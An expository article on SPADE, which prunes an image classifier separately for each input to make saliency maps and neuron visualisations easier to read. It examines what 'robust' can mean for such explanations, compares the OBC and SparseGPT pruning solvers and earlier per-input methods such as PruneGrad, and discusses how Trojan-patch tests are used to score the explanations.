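# Robustness of sparse per-example explanations of neural networks

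## What is a sparse explanation of one prediction, and what could "robust" mean for it?

A sparse per-example explanation uses a small part of a trained neural network, chosen for one input, to explain why the network gave its output for that input. For example, when an image classifier labels a photograph "boat", the explanation may be the few connections that suffice to produce the label, or a heat map computed from those connections alone. Such explanations are mainly useful for debugging, because a developer who knows what caused one wrong label can look for the same fault in other images. But someone has to choose how many connections to keep and how to pick them, and different choices might give a different explanation. Even an explanation that comes out the same every time might be wrong about the original network.

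### Networks and two ways of looking into them

A neural network for images consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before, multiplies each one by the weight of that connection, a number set in training, and adds up the products. In many image networks, the neuron then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Early layers tend to respond to edges and curves, later ones to things like ears and wheels, and the last layer of a classifier has one neuron for each class.

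Pruning a trained network means setting some of its weights, or whole neurons, to zero. The unpruned network is called the dense model. The sparsity ratio is the share of a layer's weights that pruning removes. In ResNet50, a standard image classifier, 2,048 features feed into the last layer. The usual version has 1,000 output classes, taken from the ImageNet photo collection, so that layer has about two million weights. A sparsity ratio of 0.99 leaves about 20,000 of them, or about 20 per class.

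*Feature Visualization* (2017) distinguishes two common tools for looking into such a network. A saliency map, also called an attribution, scores each pixel of a given image by how responsible it was for the network's response. Some methods compute the score from the gradient, which is how much the class output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Others cover up parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Feature visualisation instead shows what kind of image makes a neuron respond in general. It starts from random noise and uses gradients to adjust the pixels step by step until the neuron fires strongly.

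Both tools have trouble with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image network InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It responds to whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than to some subtle property that cats and cars share. The paper also points out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another such neuron, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

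The damage is easy to see in visualisations, where an image that excites the cat-and-car neuron may mix the two or show only one. It is less direct in saliency maps. A raw gradient flows back through every connection between active neurons, however little that connection contributed for this image. If a car detector is faintly active on a photo of a cat and has a large weight into the polysemantic neuron, the pixels that faintly excited it can receive high scores. This is a plausible reason why saliency maps are often noisy. In *SPADE*, Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023) conjecture that pruning helps because it reduces these overlapping meanings, but they say more evidence is needed.

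### Why prune for one input?

One could instead build a single sparse network and use it for every input. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the other layers of a ResNet50 unchanged and fitted a sparse final layer in which each ImageNet class uses 20 to 30 features. Annotators saw visualisations of five features for a class, without its name, and chose which of three images the model would score highest for that class. They chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing.

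So a single sparse network can make a real difference to human readers, but it also has costs. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.03% to 72.24%, and the network that the annotators had learned to read differed slightly from the original one that was meant to be understood. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) takes the approach further in language models, training them with most weights at zero throughout. On simple tasks, the part of the model needed for a behaviour was roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models of comparable quality. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, such training takes substantially more compute, and it remains hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

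A more basic reason to work one input at a time is that a single input needs fewer connections. A network that must handle all images needs both the cat and the car connections of its polysemantic neuron, but the car connections can be removed for one photo of a cat. SPADE prunes a fresh copy of the network for each image, keeping every layer's output close to the original on that image and on slightly altered versions of it. A saliency map or visualisation is then computed from this pruned copy, called a trace, rather than from the dense model. The dense model still makes the predictions and does not need retraining. Each image requires a new round of pruning, and the result covers only that image.

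### Three claims under one word

People who call an explanation of this kind robust may mean that a different pruning algorithm, a different random seed or a little noise in the image still produces the same connections or pixels. We call this stability.

They may instead mean that saliency maps made after pruning still score better than maps made from the dense model when the sparsity ratio, dataset or architecture changes. This doesn't require the trace to be stable, since two quite different traces may both improve the map.

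"Robust" may also mean that the explanation is true of the original dense network, which is usually called faithfulness. This depends on whether the explanation matches what that network computes on this input, not on its score or how often the same result comes back.

Moakhar and colleagues write that ablation studies show SPADE to be "robust to variations across tasks, architectures, and other parameters". Those studies mainly track a score for saliency maps, so the phrase is best read as a claim that SPADE's improvement persists across these variations. They also argue for faithfulness, but they use other tests for that, which check the explanations against the dense model.

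Stability has to be measured separately. For sets of connections or neurons, the usual measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Suppose two runs each keep 10 connections and have 6 in common. Together they contain 14 different connections, so the index is 6/14, or about 0.43, even though 60% of each run's connections also appear in the other.

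The index also depends heavily on how much each run keeps. Two random halves of a large layer have an index of about 0.33, while two random selections of 1% have an index of about 0.005. A trace at a sparsity ratio of 0.90 has ten times as many weights as a trace at 0.99, so their index is only 0.1 even if the larger trace contains all of the smaller one. A low index between traces of different sizes is therefore weak evidence of disagreement.

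### A stable, useful and false explanation

An explanation can be stable and give a lasting gain but still be false, as a small invented network shows. The network has three detectors, for a hull, water and sky, and each outputs 1 when its object is in the photo and 0 otherwise. The hull detector feeds neuron P with weight 1. The water and sky detectors feed neuron Q with weights 1 and −2. The network adds the outputs of P and Q and outputs "boat" if the total is at least 1.

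In a photo with a hull, water and sky, P gives 1. Q receives 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The total is 1, all of it due to the hull, and the answer is "boat".

Suppose a pruning method searches for two of the five connections that reproduce this total. It can keep the route from the hull through P or the route from the water through Q. The water route works because Q receives 1 and passes it on once the sky connection is gone. Both routes match the original output exactly, so the pruning objective scores them equally. Suppose the method happens to reach the water route first.

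| Photo | Total in the dense model | Total in the pruned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Hull, water and sky | 1 | 1 |
| Same photo, hull blanked out | 0 | 1 |
| Same photo, water blanked out | 1 | 0 |

This explanation stays the same under a stricter tolerance, because the match is already exact, and under a new random seed, because the search order is fixed. Every photo with all three objects yields the same two connections, so the Jaccard index between any two of their explanations is 1.

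A sparse explanation can also bring a lasting gain. Suppose the developer scores explanations by how well volunteers who have seen them guess the network's answers on new photos. In these photos, water nearly always appears with a boat. Volunteers who see the two-connection version guess correctly 90% of the time, while those who see the full wiring diagram find it confusing and guess correctly only 70% of the time. The gap reappears with photos from another harbour. But the explanation is still false, because the dense model relies on the hull and ignores the water, as the table shows.

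Neuron Q was inactive in the original network and became active only because pruning removed what was suppressing it. This example is artificial, but Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, found such neurons in the pathways that pruning selected from a real image classifier.

### What the tests vary

Papers in this area often use the term "ablation study" for two different experiments. In a method ablation, researchers change or remove part of the interpretability method and check whether its results get worse. Moakhar and colleagues, for example, pruned the layers one after another instead of in parallel, and varied the kinds of altered images they used for pruning. In a component ablation, researchers switch off part of the network itself and measure how its behaviour changes. *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying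 Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018) reports a component ablation of the classifier VGG-16. The researchers first identified the channels (groups of neurons that apply the same filter across an image) that mattered for each prediction. When they switched off the most important 1% of these in the full network, or 0.13% of all its channels, top-1 accuracy dropped by 33.84%.

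A method ablation can show stability or a lasting gain, but no number of them would have exposed the mistake about the boat. A component ablation in the dense model would have exposed it, because cutting the connection from the water detector to Q leaves the total at 1, while cutting the one from the hull detector to P lowers it to 0.

Component ablations need a control because removing almost anything may do some harm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore compares the damage from switching off a chosen set of components with that from switching off a random set of the same size and mix of component types.

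Tests on new datasets or architectures also differ in whether the researchers retuned the method. SPADE needs a sparsity ratio for every layer, and Moakhar and colleagues chose these ratios to maximise the score of the saliency method being used. They kept the ImageNet ratios when they moved to CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and Food-101, a collection of food photos, which makes those tests fixed-setting transfer. If they had searched for new ratios on the new datasets, the tests would have been retuned repetitions.

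Fixed-setting transfer is a harder test than retuned repetition, and more useful to someone who has a new dataset and no way of knowing the right answers. If it succeeds, that person has some reason to expect the old settings to help. A successful retuned repetition shows only that good settings exist for the new case and that a search can find them, given a score to search with. This is weaker evidence but still useful, especially if the researchers tune on some images and test on others. Retuning may be the only option for a new architecture, because a list of ratios for the layers of ResNet50 has no obvious meaning in a network with different layers.

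### From routing paths to prompt circuits

Cutting a network down for one input is an older idea than SPADE. In 2018 Wang and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each channel and, for each image, pushed as many gates towards zero as they could without changing the prediction. On average 13.51% of the channels remained. (They call this figure the "sparsity", so a lower number means a smaller path, the reverse of the sparsity ratio.) *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likewise defines the critical neurons for an example as a subset whose contributions alone are enough to keep its prediction unchanged. In 2021 Khakzar and colleagues objected that an unchanged prediction doesn't guarantee that the selected pathway is the one the network used.

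SPADE (preprint 2023, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024) used pruning as a preparatory step for other tools. In 2025 and 2026, much of the related work has been on circuits in language models. A circuit is a small subgraph of a network's components that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. Li and Subramani extract one circuit per prompt, for 1,000 prompts in each of six tasks, and use the Jaccard index to compare the circuits of whole tasks. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) also trace circuits prompt by prompt. They find that in the small language model GPT-2, the circuit for a single task changes with the order of the names in the sentence.

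## How does pruning a network for one example produce an explanation?

To get from one image to a SPADE trace, and from the trace to a saliency map or neuron visualisation, Moakhar and colleagues go through four steps:

1. Make a large batch of altered copies of the image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours.
2. Run the batch through the dense model and record the inputs X and the outputs Y of every layer.
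3. For each layer, look for weights W, most of them zero, that turn X into something as close to Y as possible.
4. Put these weights into a copy of the network, which becomes the trace, and run the interpretability tool on the trace.

Each column of X holds the numbers that one copy of the image sends into the layer, and each row of W holds the weights leading into one neuron. The product WX therefore gives the weighted sums of all the layer's neurons for the whole batch. (A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so there each copy supplies many columns.) Step 3 is then a minimisation with a limit on the number of weights:

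minimise ‖WX − Y‖² subject to ‖W‖₀ ≤ (1 − S) × K

The first expression is the sum of the squared differences between the sparse layer's outputs and the recorded ones. ‖W‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights, K is the number of weights in the layer, and S is the sparsity ratio. Moakhar and colleagues print the limit on nonzero weights as K × S, but they describe S in the text as the share of weights to remove. Taken literally, their formula would keep up to 99% of the weights at a ratio of 0.99.

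This formula doesn't include the predicted class. A heavily cropped copy may get a different label from the original photo, but this does no harm because the solver only fits each layer's outputs. The trace is therefore also not specific to one class. If a photo shows a boat with a dog on deck, the middle layers must still reproduce their responses to the dog, even when the developer only wants to know about "boat". The saliency method is still needed to single out the pixels that matter for one class.

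All layers can be pruned in parallel because each layer's X and Y come from the dense model. A researcher can also change one layer's ratio without pruning the others again. In the finished trace, however, each layer receives its inputs from other pruned layers, and these inputs differ somewhat from the ones the solver used. Pruning the layers in order would let later layers compensate for errors in earlier ones. Moakhar and colleagues tried this, found roughly similar saliency scores, and kept the parallel version.

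### Why one image needs thousands of copies

In their largest run, Moakhar and colleagues made 10,240 altered copies of each photo. The alterations are fairly strong. For example, a random crop may keep as little as a fifth of the picture.

A single copy of the photo would not be enough. In the last layer of ResNet50, for example, if the batch contained only the original photo, X would be one column of 2,048 numbers, and each output neuron would have a single target value to match. Any one active input could match it exactly with a suitably rescaled weight. A wheel detector and a sky detector would both give zero error, so the error could not be used to choose between them.

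The same problem appears in the algebra, because the solver needs the inverse of the matrix XXᵀ, which records how strongly each pair of inputs fires together across the batch. For this layer the matrix has 2,048 rows and columns, and it has an inverse only if X contains at least 2,048 columns that are not combinations of one another. Even with a large batch, the matrix has no inverse if some input is zero in every copy or is an exact combination of other inputs. The usual remedy is to add a small number to each diagonal entry. For ConvNext-T, a more recent image network, Moakhar and colleagues added random noise and masking to the alterations to make a non-invertible matrix less likely.

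Because of the copies, a connection that matters only when the picture is darker or more tightly cropped can also survive the pruning, so the trace describes how the network behaves on a family of similar pictures. Moakhar and colleagues want this so that the pruned weights remain suitable for inputs close to the original.

### Removing one weight and correcting the rest

Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh, who co-wrote the SPADE paper, had already developed solvers for this kind of problem to make networks smaller and reduce the computation they need. *Optimal Brain Compression* (Frantar, Singh and Alistarh, 2022) presents the more accurate one, OBC. It builds on Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method from the early 1990s that estimates the damage from removing each weight and then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

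Consider a single neuron with weights w, and let d be the change that pruning makes to them. The squared error in the neuron's output over the batch is dᵀ(XXᵀ)d. Removing weight number p forces the change in that position to be −w_p, but leaves the solver free to change every other weight. The best choice has a simple formula. If M is the inverse of XXᵀ, then

cost of removing weight p = w_p² / M_pp

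change to all the weights = −(w_p / M_pp) × column p of M

Suppose the neuron has two weights, both equal to 1, and that XXᵀ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. The 0.9 means that the two inputs nearly always fire together on these copies. If the solver drops the second weight and leaves the first alone, the change is (0, −1) and the error is 1.00. The formula also adjusts the first weight. The second diagonal entry of M is 1/0.19, so the error falls to 0.19, and the change is (0.9, −1), which raises the first weight to 1.9. Since the two inputs carry almost the same signal, one of them with nearly twice the weight can replace both. Removing both weights would give an error of 3.8, the neuron's full squared output, so the correction cuts the error from about 26% of that output to 5%.

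OBC repeats this calculation one weight at a time. At each step it removes the weight whose removal adds the least error, adjusts the others to compensate, and updates the inverse matrix. Because a weight affects only its own neuron, the solver can work through each neuron separately, record the error added by every removal, and then choose the removals that add the least error across the whole layer. One neuron may therefore lose many more connections than its neighbour. Each step is optimal given the earlier ones, but Frantar and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee the best final set of removals. Finding that set is NP-hard, so an exact search is unrealistic for large layers.

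The same procedure can be used to compress a network or to explain one image. When Frantar and colleagues compress a network, they compute XXᵀ from 1,024 random training examples, whereas SPADE uses copies of one photo. If a car detector doesn't activate on any copy of a cat photo, its entries in XXᵀ are zero or close to it, and removing its connections changes the layer's output by almost nothing, however large their weights are. On a random sample of photos, some of which show cars, removing the same connections might change the output much more.

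Every connection in the trace also exists in the dense model, but the correction changes the surviving weights, so the trace is not simply a subset of that model. In the example, the dense model gives both inputs a weight of 1, while the trace gives one input a weight of 1.9 and drops the other. A reader of the trace might conclude that the dense model ignores the dropped input. A gradient computed from the trace would be misleading in the same way, because it would be nearly twice the dense model's gradient for one input and zero for the other.

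Removing the first weight in this example would have the same effect, 0.19. A slightly different batch of copies could therefore lead to the first weight being removed instead, and the trace would then show the other input as important, with almost the same output. Inputs that are active together are common in large networks, so there is reason to expect traces to be less stable than the outputs they reproduce.

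### A faster solver

OBC is slow because each neuron loses a different set of weights, so each soon needs its own inverse matrix. For a layer with r neurons and c inputs, the running time grows with r × c³. When Frantar and colleagues compressed ResNet50, three wide layers near the end took about three quarters of the compression time.

*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) avoids most of this work by going through the inputs in the same fixed order for every neuron. When the solver removes a weight, it corrects only the weights that come later in the order. All neurons can then share one sequence of inverse matrices, and the time grows with c³ + r × c². The solver chooses which weights to remove in blocks of 128 inputs, so some inputs can still lose more connections than others. Frantar and Alistarh designed it for language models with up to 176 billion parameters, and it can prune the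 largest of these in under four and a half hours.

The drawback is a poorer correction. In the two-weight example, SparseGPT can drop the first weight with an error of only 0.19, because the second can still rise to 1.9. Dropping the second would give the full error of 1.00, because the first is already fixed by then. The two weights are therefore no longer tied, and the solver drops the first only because it comes first. Frantar and Alistarh keep whatever order the inputs happen to have. That is sensible for making a network smaller, but someone who reads the trace as an explanation should know that an arbitrary order helped decide which connections remain.

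Moakhar and colleagues call the version with this solver FastSPADE. They also found a way to prune for 25 images at once on one GPU. Their timings per image for ResNet50 are as follows.

| Version | Running the copies and computing XXᵀ | Pruning and saving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE (OBC solver) | 41 s | 15 min 51 s | 16 min 32 s |
| FastSPADE (SparseGPT solver) | 3 s | 20 s | 23 s |
| FastSPADE in batches of 25 | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |

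Examining 1,000 misclassified photos would take a developer more than eleven days with the first version and about 50 minutes with the last. The choice of solver therefore largely determines whether developers can use SPADE on a whole set of errors or only on a few puzzling cases.

### How much to remove from each layer

Moakhar and colleagues search for each layer's sparsity ratio using a score for saliency maps, computed on about 100 images. They start with the last layer, leave all the others dense, and choose the ratio that gives the highest score. They then fix that ratio and repeat the search on the layer before it, continuing until they reach the first layer.

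Moakhar and colleagues list eight pruning ratios for their experiments, from 0 to 0.99. With eight options and about 50 layers, ResNet50 has 8⁵⁰ possible combinations, of which the backward search tries about 400. Because the search never revisits a layer, it can miss that a different ratio for the last layer would work better when earlier layers are pruned more heavily. Even one round of pruning for 100 images takes more than a day with OBC, compared with under 40 minutes for FastSPADE without batches. Moakhar and colleagues concede that tuning can be demanding enough to discourage some users.

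The search runs once for each saliency method, and the resulting list of ratios is used for all images. The lists differ noticeably between methods, so a photo has no single trace. If a developer makes two kinds of saliency map for the same photo, each map comes from its own pruned network, and the maps may disagree because of the pruning as well as the methods.

The solver minimizes the error at a given ratio, but nothing limits how large that error may be, and the search selects even a very high ratio if it raises the saliency score. The search therefore favors the ratios that produce the best-scoring maps, which may not be the ratios that keep the trace closest to the dense model. How much this matters depends on whether the score measures something about the dense model.

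### Why would pruning help?

Moakhar and colleagues' conjecture about polysemantic neurons fits how the solver works. Connections for concepts absent from the image contribute little on its copies, so they should be among the first the solver removes.

A toy experiment illustrates the idea. The data are points in a plane, labelled 1 inside two separate circles, one larger than the other, and −1 everywhere else. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons learned to classify the points with nearly 100% accuracy. Its output neuron is polysemantic in the simple sense that it responds to two unrelated regions. When the researchers used feature visualisation to find points that excite this neuron, the results always lay near the centre of the larger circle, so they missed the smaller one. After the researchers pruned the network for a point in either circle, the visualisations appeared in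 that circle.

ResNet50 misclassified a photo of a matchstick and a photo of a spotlight as "lighter, igniter". The dense model's visualisation of that class gave no useful hint about either mistake. After SPADE pruned the network for each photo, the visualisation showed match heads for the matchstick and flames for the spotlight, both plausible reasons for the error.

These examples show that pruning can bring out one side of a neuron's behaviour, but the same result could arise another way. The solver fits the trace only to points or pictures near the chosen one and is not required to preserve the response anywhere else. The response to the other circle may fade only because that circle was not in the batch. The visualisation would then be more relevant to the input even if the hidden neurons were as mixed as before.

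The second piece of evidence is that noise changes the gradient's direction slightly less with SPADE. For each of 100 images, Moakhar and colleagues added random noise 100 times and computed the gradient for the target class each time. They compared pairs of gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two gradients that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The average was 0.7355 in the dense model and 0.7721 with SPADE, and SPADE had the higher value at every layer. These averages correspond to angles of about 43 and 39 degrees.

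The improvement is consistent but modest, and it fits the idea that pruning removes irrelevant paths from the gradient. It is weaker evidence about polysemantic neurons, because removing connections could steady the gradient even in a network where every neuron had one meaning. A steadier gradient is also not necessarily more accurate. A purely linear model would score a perfect 1, since its gradient is the same for every input, but it might still describe the original network badly. Moakhar and colleagues don't say they pruned the network again for each noisy picture, so the test probably measures how steady the gradient is within one trace, not whether noisy versions of a photo would lead to similar traces.

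Moakhar and colleagues attribute the better visualisations to the disentangling of polysemantic neurons more firmly in some places than in others. In the abstract on the ICML conference page, they write that they "demonstrate" this cause. That sentence is missing from the abstract in the conference proceedings, and in the paper itself they present the idea only as a conjecture. The wording on the project page, *sparsity for interpretability*, is that the neurons "probably became mono-semantic".

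This is still a conjecture, because neither the toy experiment nor the noise test checks it directly. A direct test would count the kinds of image that activate each neuron before and after pruning, and check whether saliency maps improve most where the neurons had responded to the most kinds of image.

### PruneGrad and the claim to be first

In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues used a method called PruneGrad to show that pruning a trained network for a single example can make it easier to interpret. Moakhar and colleagues write that they show this "for the first time", but their paper came several years later.

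PruneGrad removes neurons instead of single weights. It scores each neuron by the absolute value of the product of its activation and the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This score estimates how much the output would change if the neuron were set to zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.2, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 3 scores 1.5 and is more likely to stay. PruneGrad switches off the lowest-scoring neurons and uses the gradient of the remaining network as the saliency map. This takes two backward passes, which is far less computation than solving a minimisation problem for every layer.

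Khakzar and colleagues also set the amount of pruning differently, choosing a threshold at which the output changed by 15% on average over 1,000 validation images. For ResNet50, this meant removing about 70% of the neurons. Roughly half can be removed without changing the output. Unlike SPADE's search, the threshold explicitly limits the average drift from the original prediction. The remaining neurons also keep their original weights, so one connection can't compensate for the loss of another the way it does in the two-weight example.

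PruneGrad is cruder, however. It scores neurons one at a time, so if two neurons have low scores because either one is enough on its own, it may remove both. It also has to keep or remove a polysemantic neuron as a whole, whereas SPADE can cut a single connection between two neurons that both remain active. Separating a polysemantic neuron's meanings would often require this kind of cut.

Khakzar and colleagues tested whether the pruning helped. In one experiment they removed the pixels that a saliency map ranked highest from every image in a dataset, retrained the network on the altered images, and measured how far its accuracy fell. A larger fall suggests that the removed pixels contained useful information. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and Birdsnap, a dataset of bird photos, PruneGrad's maps caused a much larger fall than the raw gradient of the dense model. Pruning 95% of the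 neurons gave worse results than more moderate pruning. The basic version of PruneGrad did not beat GradCAM, an existing saliency method without pruning, but a variant that computed the map at a later layer did.

They attribute the improvement to the removal of neurons that contribute little to the prediction. In the dense model, a small change to the image can affect the output through many such neurons. After pruning, the change can act only through neurons that matter, so the gradient reflects the important parts of the image. This explanation doesn't involve polysemantic neurons, and it would also account for SPADE's steadier gradients. That is another reason not to treat the separation of meanings as the established cause.

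Another precedent is a 2018 method by Wang and colleagues, which selects a routing path for each image. In 2021, Khakzar and colleagues selected neurons by their contribution to a prediction and used the gradient along the resulting pathway as a saliency map. SPADE cites none of these papers, and its comparison with earlier work covers only methods that produce one sparse network for all inputs.

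SPADE's claim to be first is therefore wrong as stated. It is more defensible to say that SPADE was the first method to prune individual weights for one image, correct the remaining weights, and pass the result to many different tools. These include feature visualisation, which normally gives the same picture of a neuron whatever the input. PruneGrad was a single saliency method with pruning built in.

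## How can the explanation be scored when the true reason for a prediction is unknown?

For an ordinary photo, nobody has a correct saliency map to compare an explanation with. A person can draw a box around a boat, but if the network recognizes boats by the surrounding water, the correct map marks the water instead. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues describe this as a paradox in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026). Checking an explanation requires precise knowledge of how the model behaves, but people want explanations because they lack that knowledge.

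Moakhar and colleagues use different tests for different tools. For saliency maps, they train a network to make a mistake whose cause they know. They also remove a map's highest-ranked pixels from ordinary photos and see whether the prediction changes. For neuron visualisations, they ask volunteers which part of a photo the visualisation points to.

### Trojan patches

A Trojan, also called a backdoor, is a fault that somebody deliberately trains into a network so that a chosen trigger causes a chosen wrong output. *What Do You See?* (2020) used Trojans to test seven saliency map methods and found that only one could identify the whole trigger with high confidence.

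SPADE's version of the test follows *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), in which Casper, Li and colleagues pasted a small picture, such as a smiley emoji, into one in every 3,000 training photos and relabelled those photos "bullfrog". The picture measured 64 × 64 pixels and the photos 224 × 224. They varied the picture's colours and position, and blurred its edges so that the network wouldn't just learn to detect a sharp square. After two more rounds of training, the network labelled 95.8% of new photos with the smiley as bullfrogs.

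Moakhar and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to give a planted label to photos containing any of four emoji patches, using 400 ImageNet photos for each patch. Two patches work on any photo, one makes the network label red wolves as geese, and one makes it label wallets as orangutans. The network gave the planted label to 73.2% of patched photos. Moakhar and colleagues score only photos that the network classified correctly without the patch and gave the planted label with it. They argue that these photos should contain very little evidence for the planted label outside the patch. A good saliency map for that label should therefore rank the patch pixels above all others.

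The Trojan AUC is the probability that a random pixel in the patch has a higher score than a random pixel outside it. For example, an image might have six pixels, two of them in the patch. A map gives the patch pixels scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the others 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first patch pixel scores higher than all four outside pixels and the second scores higher than three, so the patch pixel is higher in seven of the eight possible pairs and the AUC is 87.5%. A tie counts as half, and random scores give an AUC of about 50%.

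The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare methods that use different scales, but it does not measure contrast. A map that gives the patch 0.51 and everything else 0.50 gets an AUC of 100%, although a person would see a nearly uniform grey.

AUC values above 90% can also sound better than they are. If SPADE's patches are the same size as those of Casper and colleagues, 4,096 pixels lie inside the patch and 46,080 outside. At an AUC of 91%, an average of about 4,100 outside pixels rank above each patch pixel, which is about as many as the patch contains. At 96.55%, the average is still about 1,600.

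### Results on ResNet50

Moakhar and colleagues tested ten saliency methods on 111 patched ImageNet photos. Most of the methods start from the gradient. For example, Guided Backprop discards negative gradients at each ReLU, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a relevance score back from layer to layer. Occlusion instead covers one rectangle of the image at a time, while LIME masks regions and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses.

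| Method | Dense | Sparse final layer | FastSPADE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 87.87 | 88.05 | 93.91 | 96.21 |
| Gradient × input | 85.44 | 85.59 | 90.61 | 95.10 |
| DeepLift | 94.10 | 94.21 | 95.07 | 96.55 |
| LRP | 90.81 | 93.99 | 98.03 | 99.21 |
| Guided Backprop | 95.73 | 95.82 | 95.81 | 97.08 |
| Guided GradCAM | 98.03 | 98.00 | 97.75 | 98.37 |
| LIME | 90.69 | 91.83 | 93.94 | 95.47 |
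| Occlusion | 88.29 | 87.84 | 90.90 | 95.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 89.61 | 89.89 | 93.55 | 96.10 |
| GradientSHAP | 89.51 | 89.82 | 93.80 | 96.03 |
| Average | 91.01 | 91.50 | 94.34 | 96.55 |

SPADE improves all ten methods, and FastSPADE improves all except Guided GradCAM. The gains are largest for LRP and the two simplest gradient methods, and small where the dense map was already good. Some of the advantage arises because Moakhar and colleagues chose the pruning ratios for each method to maximise this same score. They give no error margins for the 111 photos.

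The sparse final layer in the table comes from Wong and colleagues, who fit it by regression with a penalty on both the squares and the absolute values of the weights (an "elastic net"). The penalty on absolute values pushes most weights to exactly zero. This makes the most heavily weighted features more informative. With only the top ten features per class, the sparse layer classifies 69.78% of ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 58.46% for the dense layer.

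It hardly helps saliency maps, though. The average rises by half a point, and almost two thirds of that gain comes from LRP. This is probably because the earlier layers stay dense, so a gradient still reaches the pixels through all the original connections. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Wong and colleagues choose the sparsest layer whose accuracy is within 5% of the best, whereas SPADE's search directly optimizes the Trojan AUC.

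A larger run used only FastSPADE with LRP, but covered all 21,121 ImageNet validation photos that met the selection rule. The average rose from 90.15 to 96.56, so the improvement for LRP doesn't depend on a lucky choice of 111 photos.

The size of the average gain is less certain because Moakhar and colleagues weight the four patches equally. ImageNet has only 50 validation photos per class. If they tested the red wolf patch only on red wolves and the wallet patch only on wallets, as their table suggests, at most 100 photos determine half of the average. The two patches that work on any photo gained 2.5 and 7.0 points. If they tested these two on equal numbers of photos, the average gain per photo would be about 4.7 points instead of 6.4.

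### Is the patch really the whole reason?

For the two patches tied to one class, the patch may be only part of the reason for the prediction. When Casper and colleagues planted such a Trojan, they also put the patch on photos from other classes and left those labels unchanged. The network then had to learn that the patch means "goose" only on a red wolf, so the wolf is part of the true reason, but a map that correctly marks it gets a lower score.

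Moakhar and colleagues don't mention adding such counterexamples. In their large run, however, the dense network's maps scored lowest on these two patches, at 86.75 and 86.73, compared with 96.23 and 90.92 for the other two. We would expect this if the wolf and the wallet mattered, but the patches also look different, so four scores aren't enough to tell whether they did.

The network may also have learned to recognise only part of the patch. In *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 candidate patterns for each network to find others that would set off a planted backdoor. Many lay far from the original trigger but produced the planted label even more reliably. *DeBackdoor* (2025) reports a similar result for texture, with reconstructed triggers that looked very different from the real ones and were usually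 more effective. Training a network to respond to one trigger evidently makes it respond to a range of others too.

An accurate map can score lower than an inaccurate one. Suppose the network in the six-pixel example uses only one of the two patch pixels. An accurate map assigns 1 to that pixel and 0 to the others. The second patch pixel then ties with all four outside pixels, so the map's AUC is (4 + 2)/8, or 75%. A map that wrongly marks both patch pixels scores 100%.

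Rankings also depend on how researchers turn a map into a score. Ya and colleagues re-examined the procedure from *What Do You See?* (2020), which measures the overlap between the trigger and the pixels a map marks as important. They selected as many top-ranked pixels as the trigger contains, instead of using a fixed threshold, and made two smaller corrections. After these changes, LIME rose from an average rank of 6.25 out of seven methods to first place on the small images of CIFAR-10.

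The results of Casper and colleagues similarly disagree with SPADE's. They tested 16 saliency methods by how strongly the map correlates with the outline of the patch. Only Occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network. Five other methods beat the edge detector on average, but Guided Backprop did not. Guided Backprop ranks second of ten by Trojan AUC on SPADE's dense ResNet50, and Occlusion ranks eighth.

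A high Trojan AUC doesn't prove that a map is faithful. Guided Backprop scores 95.73, but its maps are known to change little when researchers randomise the network's weights, so they must depend largely on the picture and only weakly on what the network has learned. These maps can highlight a bright emoji pasted onto a photo because the emoji has many contours.

This objection is weaker against SPADE's gain than against the scores themselves, because the emoji is equally conspicuous before and after pruning. But pruning might raise the AUC partly by making maps follow conspicuous contours more closely. An edge detector's AUC on the same photos would show how high a map could score by following contours alone, but Moakhar and colleagues don't report one.

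An explanation method that locates Trojan triggers perfectly may still explain ordinary mistakes poorly. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a Trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and label, so finding one may be much easier than real debugging. Moakhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well the test applies when the evidence for a class is spread across the photo. For example, a network may mistake a matchstick for a lighter because of the flame, the shape and the dark background together, in which case there is no single patch to find.

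### Adding and removing pixels

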